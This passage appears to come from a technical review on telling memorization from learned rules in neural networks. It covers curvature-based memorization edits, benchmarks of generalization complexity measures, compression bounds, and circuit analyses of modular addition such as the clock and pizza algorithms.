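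The damage to arithmetic may occur because the model stores many sums as separate facts, or because it computes them with a precise algorithm that little else uses. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions could hold sophisticated structure of this second kind. The angle-adding rule for modular addition would be an example if a language model contained it, because only a tiny fraction of ordinary text would require it. Average curvature therefore separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, and a compact algorithm can be in either group.

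Reducing the rank of the matrices by keeping only their strongest directions worked nearly as well as the curvature edit. It reduced exact recitation to 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, and raised perplexity slightly less. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-weight version of the model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after that edit and 39.6% after the rank reduction.

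The edit also suggests that the Pythia rounding test is a poor measure of verbatim memorization. The edit raised OLMo-2's perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of only 0.18, so a model can evidently stop reciting most of its memorized passages well before its loss rises by 0.5. The LLC estimates for Pythia would probably miss much of this memorization too, because at those sampler settings a direction with low average curvature adds almost nothing to the estimate.

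### When the separation depends on the data

Image classifiers allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can give some images random labels, which the network can learn only by memorizing them. When Merullo and colleagues edited a classifier trained with 10% random labels, its accuracy on those labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of these images to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images also improved.

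Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studied smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to a standard training set. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions of the first layer preserved almost all the accuracy on real images, but the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. As they kept more directions in the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together, so no choice of directions separated the two.

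When Merullo and colleagues tested mislabelled photographs, the result depended on which images they used to measure curvature. Correctly labelled images gave a clear separation across the whole network. A sample of the full training set, including the wrong labels, gave no clear separation across the network, although some remained in individual layers. This is a practical problem for language models, because nobody has a version of the training text without any memorized material. Merullo and colleagues still got a useful separation from ordinary text, perhaps because each memorized passage was a tiny part of it.

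Bernstein and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from small transformers that had memorized the in-context regression tasks they were trained on. This recovered about half of the models' lost ability on new tasks. The researchers warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

### Measuring one component at a time

Another way to divide the total is to let only part of the model vary. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies LLC-style sampling to single attention heads, MLP blocks and layers at different points in training. It measures loss only on predictions of closing brackets, so the estimate reflects one skill instead of all the model's knowledge. A high value means the component's weights matter for predicting closing brackets, whether the component follows a rule or recalls familiar sequences.

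The method's speed makes such surveys possible but reduces accuracy somewhat. The experiment produced 49,588 estimates, but each sampling run for a head or an MLP block had only 160 steps. The averages include the early steps that the standard procedure discards, so the values could be too low. The loss also averages over all positions in the text, including those without a closing bracket, so the estimate depends on how often closing brackets occur.

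According to *Math for AI safety*, related estimators have already found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-weight language model. Researchers still have to find out what each one computes.

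## Testing complexity measures across many networks

Researchers were using single numbers to predict how well networks generalize before anyone had described grokking. They usually tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error, and mostly studied image classifiers trained on correct labels. Such networks probably all mix general rules with stored examples, so ranking them is harder than telling a pure lookup table from a rule.

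*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gave early evidence against the weight norm as a complexity measure. Networks with more hidden units generalized better on handwritten digits, but above 128 units their weight norm also grew.

### Ranking thousands of image classifiers

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They picked three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Training one network for every combination gave 2,187, and repeat runs and a second image dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted which networks generalized better. They calculated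 about 40 complexity measures for each network.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs where the network with higher complexity also has the larger gap, minus the share where it has the smaller gap. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. A single setting can dominate this score. A measure that depended only on depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowered that measure's score to 0.11.

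| Measure | All pairs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Squared weight norm | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.05 |
| Sum of stable ranks | −0.01 | −0.90 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity to relative weight changes | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

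The weight norm ranked only about 54% of pairs of networks correctly. It did worst on dropout, which tended to increase the norm while reducing the generalization gap. The spectral bound, which multiplies the largest singular values of all the layers, ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. The path norm did better. It is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones, so it doesn't change if the weights into a ReLU are multiplied by a positive constant and the weights out of it are divided by the same constant.

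The best measure is the largest proportional change to the weights, in the worst direction, that keeps training error within 10%. Like the LLC, it depends on how precisely the weights must be set, but it uses one fixed tolerance. The study did not test the LLC or compressed file size.

Stable rank, the closest of these measures to effective rank, is more promising than its overall score suggests. Networks with a higher sum of stable ranks across layers tended to have a larger generalization gap when batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimizer or weight decay varied, with scores from 0.33 to 0.74. This relationship didn't hold when depth varied, because adding layers increases the sum, while deeper networks had smaller gaps. Rank may therefore be useful for comparing networks of the same shape, even if not across different shapes.

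### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that averages hide failures, and argued that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst prediction. They trained about 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and image set. In each test, they compared two combinations that differed in one setting and counted how often a measure incorrectly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap.

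One study tested 24 complexity measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks, checking whether each measure correctly predicted which network in a pair would generalize better. For every measure, there was at least one change of setting where the prediction was wrong on every pair.

That standard is harsh, since one bad result among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. But when depth changed, many measures failed in most of the tests. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in test error large enough to measure reliably. The measures still contained some information. When Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure to the generalization gap, many of these fits had a smaller worst-case error than a constant prediction.

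Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. But some of them grew with the size of the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. More data generally reduces test error, yet in the efficiency argument for grokking, a norm that grows this way is a sign of a lookup table, so these networks could easily be mistaken for memorizers.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to explain why a norm can predict generalization without causing it. This simpler model separates two classes with a flat boundary, using the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A small norm then means the classes are far apart, which supports a valid bound on the error. But multiplying the trained weights by 10 makes the norm ten times larger without changing how the model classifies any example. The clamp experiments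 on grokking don't contradict this, because they changed the norm during training, when it can affect what the network learns.

### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures calculated from trained networks are fragile, meaning that minor changes in training can alter them drastically while barely affecting test error. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm:

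| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm with little data | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. It fell slowly with gradient descent but rose about a hundredfold with Adam at the same learning rate. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the output scores, which lowers the cross-entropy loss.

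Their experiment with corrupted labels is the most relevant to memorization. As the share of wrong labels grew, the path norm trended in opposite directions at two Adam learning rates that differed tenfold. Some measures based on how much noise the weights tolerate were steadier, but they typically didn't change with the share of wrong labels. One of them also gave nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty.

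Zhang and Louis agree that a good complexity measure should respond to an optimizer's effect on what a network learns, but say the measure should not change when the network's predictions stay the same. Their optimizer comparison can't fully settle whether existing measures fail this test, because networks with equal test error can make different predictions. Their proof about networks with normalization layers is more convincing because it shows that two training schedules can produce exactly the same function at every step while the weights differ in size by orders of magnitude.

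One generalization bound is based on the probability that random weights would fit the training set. It correctly ranked the image datasets by difficulty, but it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it would give the same value for a network before and after grokking.

### What a tight compression bound measures

Zhang and Louis also examined the tightest existing compression bounds, which Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. These bounds add the training error of a compressed network to a penalty for its description length. In Zhang and Louis's tests, the compressed network made many training errors, even though modern networks often make almost none before compression. As the training set grew, this error rose toward the compressed network's test error, while the description-length penalty stayed nearly flat for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

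The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network did about equally badly on training and test examples. The bound is still valid for the compressed network, but Zhang and Louis conclude that it arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme more than how the original network generalizes. The same caution applies to DeMoss and colleagues' compressed files, because their loss tolerance lets the simplified network differ noticeably from the original.

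### Encoding the labels during learning

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* measures prequential regret, which doesn't require compressing the weights. It takes the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with Ollivier and Blier's incremental encoding, using up to 40 blocks of training examples, and subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. If the labels take 400 bits block by block and 10 bits with the final network, the regret is 390 bits.

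A theorem shows that this regret is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, provided that the final network fits its labels well and its weights don't reveal those labels too precisely. According to the paper, this condition fails under strong memorization, the case that matters most here. The problem may be minor in practice, because the total before the subtraction is an upper limit on average even without this condition.

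A bigger problem is that the "description length" in this theorem is zero on modular addition whether the network has memorized its answers or learned the rule. It is the number of extra bits needed to identify the weights for someone who knows the training inputs, the training procedure and how labels depend on inputs. That person could work out every answer and repeat the training, so they would need no extra bits. The regret could still be large, because a network trained on a small part of the table can't predict the next block.

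In experiments with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated with the generalization gap at 0.92. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set correlated at 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. The regret's correlation was similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, though three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

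The high correlation is not very surprising, because the regret includes something close to a test. The last block holds about an eighth of the training set, and the network that encodes it has not yet trained on those examples, so the block's code length is an ordinary test loss. Earlier blocks provide the same kind of test for networks trained on less data. The correlations also pool all the settings, so they don't meet the stricter standards of Jiang and colleagues or Dziugaite and colleagues. None of the networks was trained on random labels.

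The paper also derives a guarantee about test error from the regret, but the guarantee is empty because it allows every test answer to be wrong even when the regret is zero. Its proof includes a term for specifying which examples belong to the training set. With four training examples and two test examples, there are 15 possible splits. If a network gets all four training examples right and both test examples wrong, a random split would separate them this way with probability 1/15. The guarantee excludes only outcomes less likely than 1/15 times a factor below 1, so it can't exclude this one. The same calculation works for any number of examples.

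### Why the logic works in one direction

The simpler bound that DeMoss and colleagues use gives a meaningful guarantee about a network's error on new examples if the network's description is short enough. For the guarantee to hold, the training examples must be a random sample from the same source as the new examples, and the choice of code must not depend on the training examples. The description must also reproduce the network that the bound is applied to.

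The guarantee also implies that a network with a large gap between training and test error is very unlikely to have a short description. A network that stored the answers for 20% of the addition table and guessed the rest would almost certainly need a description of at least 576 bytes.

But a long description doesn't imply a large gap, partly because the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on description length, and a better compressor might produce a smaller file. Suppose a layer has 512 hidden units in random order. Recording that order takes up to 484 bytes, although reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. A compressor that sorts the units first can leave out those bytes, so the same network will look more complex if the compressor doesn't sort them.

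Leftover noise can also make even the shortest possible description of the weights long. Showing from complexity alone that a network stores a table would require a lower limit on the description length of its function, which a compressor can't provide. Errors on new examples can provide one through the bound, but those errors already show that the network doesn't generalize.

### Compact rules that are wrong

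A short description doesn't show that a network has learned the right rule. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. In this account, memorization is the extreme case with no compression. But a network can compress its training data by using the wrong regularity. For example, an image classifier might rely on texture or background because these happened to match the labels during training.

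Freeborn cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return its input unchanged. The network worked on other even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. The training data also fit other simple rules, such as "round down to an even number".

Description length can favour the wrong rule, as it would for modular addition if the training set included only pairs whose sum is below 113. Ordinary addition, `lambda a,b:a+b`, fits them all in 14 bytes, while the correct program takes 20. The two-part code is therefore shorter with ordinary addition, which is wrong for the other 6,328 pairs, almost half of the table. The generalization bound doesn't rule out this error, because it covers only new examples from the same source as the training set. A test set of pairs with sums below 113 wouldn't reveal it either.

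To detect memorization, Freeborn suggests combining a compression measure with a robustness test, which changes features that shouldn't matter and checks whether the predictions stay the same. For modular addition, one could add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b. A table with guesses for the missing pairs would usually fail this test. Ordinary addition, without the modulus, would pass even on pairs where its answer is wrong, because it gives 150 for both 100 + 50 and 101 + 49. The test also requires knowing which changes shouldn't matter, and for an unfamiliar task that may mean knowing much of the rule already.

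## What circuit analysis adds

Circuit analysis can identify the rule that researchers must know to run a robustness test. They work out what the parts of a network compute, then change those parts and check whether the answers change as expected.

### Confirming that a network adds angles

Nanda and colleagues first wrote each coordinate of the embedding as a sum of waves over the 113 numbers. Random weights would spread over all 56 possible frequencies, but only six had noticeable strength in the trained embedding, and the later layers used five of them.

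Waves in the embedding are only a hint, so they also worked out what the rule requires of the later weights. Each frequency needs one direction for cos(w(a + b)) and one for sin(w(a + b)). The combined matrix that leads from the MLP block's hidden units to the scores should therefore have ten directions. Ten directions of the predicted form reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the hidden units supplied roughly

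44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). The school identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the search for frequencies did nothing to guarantee that.

Finally, they replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss. Guessing would give 4.73:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
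| Keep only the hidden units' cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Most of the deletions that should be harmless improved the loss, so the deleted material was mainly noise. An effective rank near 10 would have been consistent with these results, but it would not have shown that the ten directions encode the cosine and sine of a sum. Circuit analysis takes a lot of manual work, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledge would have to be automated for larger models.

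### Restricted and excluded loss

Two losses based on these deletions can be tracked through training. The restricted loss keeps only a constant and the parts of the scores that vary as cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. It falls when the rule alone begins to give correct answers. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and is measured only on training questions. It rises when the network can no longer answer those questions without the rule.

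An idealized lookup table shows why the two numbers separate a table from a rule. Suppose it gives each of its 3,831 stored answers a score of 20 and everything else a score of zero. Its stored answers are spread over all frequencies, so the restricted scores retain very little of them. The right answer's restricted score is about

20 × 0.3 × 10/113 = 0.53,

where 0.3 is the share of questions in the training set and 10/113 is the share of the directions kept. The restricted loss is then about 4.2, not much better than guessing. Removing the key frequencies leaves the stored answers with scores of about 19.5, so the excluded loss stays near zero.

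Restricted accuracy would be a bad substitute for restricted loss, because this kind of filter can raise the accuracy of even a crude lookup table from 0.88% to 100%. Restricted loss is safer because it depends on how far the correct answer's logit is above the others.

Nanda and colleagues call steps 1,400 to 9,400 of the main run circuit formation. During this period, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. In the next period, which they call cleanup, weight decay removed what was left of the lookup table. The excluded loss levelled off, the test loss dropped, and the squared weight norm, which had been falling smoothly, fell sharply.

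### Which change the complexity measures detect

Mehendale and Chopra calculated similar losses for the 29 transformers that grokked and compared them with the output count, the number of directions needed to keep a network's outputs within 10%:

| Event | Average step relative to the grokking onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down | −1,966 |
| Excluded loss halfway up | −1,026 |
| Output count halfway down, MLP block output | −957 |
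| Output count halfway down, MLP block input | −862 |
| Output count halfway down, unembedding | −741 |
| Output count halfway down, embedding | +26 |
| Steepest fall in effective rank, MLP block input | +905 |

In three of the four matrices, the output count falls at about the same time as the excluded loss rises, roughly 1,000 steps after the restricted loss has fallen halfway. The counts therefore show when the table disappears, not when the rule arrives. This makes sense because the rule adds a few directions to matrices in which the table already uses many, so the total can't fall much until the table disappears. Effective rank changes even later.

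Mehendale and Chopra describe this as the cleanup phase. In the run that defined the phases, though, the excluded loss rose during circuit formation and was level during cleanup. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since in either phase the excluded loss can rise only if the rest of the network gets worse at the training questions. The phases may also overlap more in some networks than in others. Test accuracy was already about 60% when the output counts had fallen halfway, whereas the test loss in Nanda and colleagues' network stayed flat throughout circuit formation.

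The halfway point of the excluded loss is also a rough marker. Three thousand steps before the onset, this loss averaged 4.8, already worse than the 4.57 from guessing among 97 answers, and by the onset it was 16.2. Above the guessing level, the loss mainly measures how confident the rest of the network is in wrong answers, so the table may have lost much of its influence earlier than the halfway point suggests.

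The restricted loss reveals the rule well before effective rank does, but researchers can compute it only in hindsight, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when a network would grok.

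### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both learn a rule for the same task but learn different rules. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which could only mix the two numbers in fixed proportions. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

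The networks with ordinary attention appeared to add the angles by multiplying cosines and sines, as in the rule described above. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. The networks with constant attention used the pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of the two numbers to get a point inside the circle and works out the answer from that point's direction.

On a clock face, the midpoints between 3 and 5 and between 2 and 6 both lie in the direction of 4. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, toward 10. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 8 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line to find the sum.

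To do so, it must treat opposite directions as the same, which absolute values make possible. If the midpoint lies at angle t, then

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and doubling the angle removes the difference between opposite directions. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, while the clock needs multiplication.

The pizza has a weakness, though. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. More generally, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores at one frequency:

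clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's confidence when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. When a single circle was isolated in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

### Whether the four measures separate them

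Effective rank is unlikely to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both use the same number of dimensions for each frequency. Both use a cosine and a sine in the embedding. After the numbers are combined, the clock's circle and the pizza's disc each span two dimensions.

A functional count could differ between the clock and pizza networks, because the pizza needs more circles to cover the inputs that each one handles poorly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles of the embedding, or six directions, the clock network answered every question correctly, but the pizza network got 91.4%. With six circles, or 12 directions, the pizza network also answered every question correctly. But a count of 12 would not show that a network is a pizza, since a clock network could have learned more frequencies.

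The LLC seems no better suited to telling the clock and pizza algorithms apart. The hackathon estimates for addition barely changed with the number of frequencies. The accompanying code, Panickssery and Vaintrob's *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, instead distinguishes the algorithms by comparing the waves after the embedding with those just before the final scores. A wave of frequency k stays at k in a clock but also appears at 2k in a pizza.

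Weight norm or compressed size might differ between networks that use the Clock and Pizza algorithms, because Pizza can work without attention scores and might leave the weights that compute them unused. But both measures also depend on the number of frequencies, the size of the scores and leftover noise. Even a reliable difference would show only that one network is smaller.

Zhong and colleagues instead derived two measures from the algorithms themselves. Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to a's embedding affects the logits in the same way as a small change to b's. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b. Their example pizza network had values of 99% and 0.17, and their clock network had 33% and 0.85. These measures work only because someone had already worked out how each algorithm would behave.

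### A dispute over the two algorithms

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock does not occur naturally and that both kinds of transformer use essentially the same method. The researchers downloaded one trained clock and one trained pizza from the original study and examined the inputs to the hidden units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the pizza's disc.

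They also proved that the clock's circle can't arise if the input to each hidden unit is one wave in a plus one wave in b. The inputs then form a disc, which spans two dimensions, or a torus, which spans four, depending on how the phases of the two waves are related. A network that received the two embeddings side by side formed the torus. Rank can therefore distinguish the disc from the torus, but networks with either shape can add correctly.

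The theorem excludes the clock by assumption, because a clock needs products of waves before the hidden units. Its relevance therefore depends on how well the assumption describes trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that it fits most units well, but that some units in transformers with ordinary attention contain an added term that depends on a + b. This term looks like a weak version of the clock's multiplication. They also found a "very strong" difference in gradient symmetry between the two kinds of transformer in a statistical test, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics. Their narrower claim that neither of the original scores always separates the two kinds of network is more convincing.

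*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) defends a similar view at a more abstract level. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, a unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it, because its response repeats every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together single out one, as they also do in the clock network. Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail one counts as part of the algorithm.

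### A circuit statistic that rises without the rule

A number derived from a known circuit can be as misleading as a general complexity measure. The Fourier concentration score measures how closely weights resemble a single wave. Mehendale and Chopra split the weights of each hidden unit, or each coordinate of the embedding, into frequencies, then squared each frequency's share of the power and added up the results. Frequencies k and p − k count separately, so a pure wave scores 1/2 and an equal mixture of two waves scores 1/4. Weights without structure score about 0.02 to 0.03.

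They tested the score as an early warning of grokking, with an alarm that went off when the score rose three standard deviations above its average from a baseline period at the start of training. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the alarm came before the onset of grokking in all 14 transformers that grokked in their first set, by a median of 7,625 steps. But it also went off in all seven transformers that never grokked.

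Some of those seven alarms may not have been entirely false. The networks ended with test accuracies between 2% and 13%, and guessing gives 1%, so a few were probably learning the rule slowly. But the alarm also went off for the five MLPs trained on shuffled labels, which had no rule to learn. In the MLPs that grokked, the alarm nearly always came at the first measurement after the baseline period, whether that period lasted 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, so the apparent warning time was just the time left before grokking after the chosen baseline period.

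Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of statistic, baseline and threshold on the MLP. Only one gave early warnings in every network that grokked and no false alarms. It used the size of the gradient, which can be measured without any knowledge of the circuit. One success in 63 attempts could easily be luck, and they treat the result as exploratory.

### Competing explanations of the same weights

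Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120, by carrying out one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such tasks by multiplying matrices. Each element a has a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network scores a candidate c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

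ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. When c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so angle addition is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on the rearrangements of five objects. Traces from two sets of matrices, one 4 × 4 and one 1 × 1, explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. Using only those traces reduced the test loss by 70%. The embeddings had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the 16 + 1 entries in one matrix of each size. The researchers describe the embeddings as memorized lookup tables that convert each element (here, a rearrangement) into its matrices. So even a network with a general rule contains a table, though the table's size depends on the number of elements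 rather than the number of training questions.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the hidden units in such networks instead detect cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, the 120 rearrangements fall into five blocks of 24 according to where the first object ends up. A network can find the combined rearrangement by keeping track of such blocks, without multiplying any matrices.

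Both explanations can fit the same embeddings. The 25 yes-or-no questions of the form "does object i end up in position j?", treated as functions of the rearrangement, span 17 dimensions, one for a constant and 16 that are exactly those of the 4 × 4 matrices. An embedding that only encodes answers to questions about blocks would therefore look like one that stores matrices. Deleting those 16 dimensions would damage the network under either explanation, so telling the explanations apart requires testing what the hidden units do with the embeddings.

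In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for a more complete description to unify the two accounts. They checked it by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy, rather than relying only on correlations and deletions.

### Proofs built on an explanation

One can easily prove that a network adds correctly modulo 113 by running it on all 12,769 input pairs and checking the answers. This proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes impractical when there are too many possible inputs. A shorter proof has to use some structure in the weights to cover many inputs at once.

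In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) judged explanations of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list by using them to prove guarantees of accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main difficulty is that explanations are approximate. A proof has to assume that each leftover error does as much harm as possible, and over several steps these worst cases can add up until the guarantee is useless.

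Compact proofs come closer than any of the four measures to certifying that a network has learned a rule. If a network has stored thousands of unrelated answers, a proof of its accuracy has to cover them more or less one by one, because they share no structure that could shorten it. A proof much shorter than the list of questions would show that the network is accurate and that its accuracy has a compact explanation. It would also cover every input, whereas the compression bounds apply only to new examples drawn at random from the same source as the training set. However, a network may have a rule even if researchers fail to find a short proof.

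The pizza algorithm shows what a gap in an explanation looks like. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP block doubles the angle by running it on every input, so their account of this step was itself a list of results. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the step as numerical integration. For any angle t,

∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos 2t,

where φ runs once around the circle. Each hidden unit has its own φ and contributes one term to a sum that approximates the integral. A few hundred units with well-spread angles then give nearly the right result for every t, and the remaining error is something a proof can bound without trying all the inputs.

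### The description length of a mechanism

Description length can also guide the search for circuits. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) looked for simple components that add up to a network's original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. They wanted a short description of what the network does on each input, whereas a compressed file describes all of its weights at once.

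*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to language models. The method first finds small pieces, each within a single weight matrix, and then groups pieces from different matrices into larger components. The grouping minimizes a description length with two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to name the components active on an input, which is log₂ k bits per active component if there are k components in total. The second is the total rank of the active components, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient.

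With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. If two rank-one pieces are always active together, merging them saves about 10 bits each time they are active and leaves the total rank at 2. If they are never active together, merging saves almost nothing and raises the rank from 1 to 2 on every input that uses either piece. The method therefore tends to merge pieces that are active together and keep the others separate.

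This kind of description length is not necessarily shorter for a rule than for a table. Suppose a network stored 3,831 answers in separate rank-one components. Each training question would involve a single component, which takes about 12 bits to identify. The angle-adding rule uses all its frequencies on every question, so its description for one question could easily be longer. The total description length might not distinguish the table from the rule, but the decomposition would, because it shows how often each component is active. The table would have thousands of components that are each active on one question, while the rule would have a few that are active on all of them.

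*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a general standard for explanations. It measures how complex an explanation is and how faithful it is to the network, and gives conditions under which a less complex representation is guaranteed to yield a better explanation. The framework covers how to divide a network into parts, but leaves describing those parts and validating the descriptions for separate treatment. Like the usual definitions of complexity, it assumes unlimited computing power. People don't have that, so the shortest explanation of a network may be one that nobody can follow.
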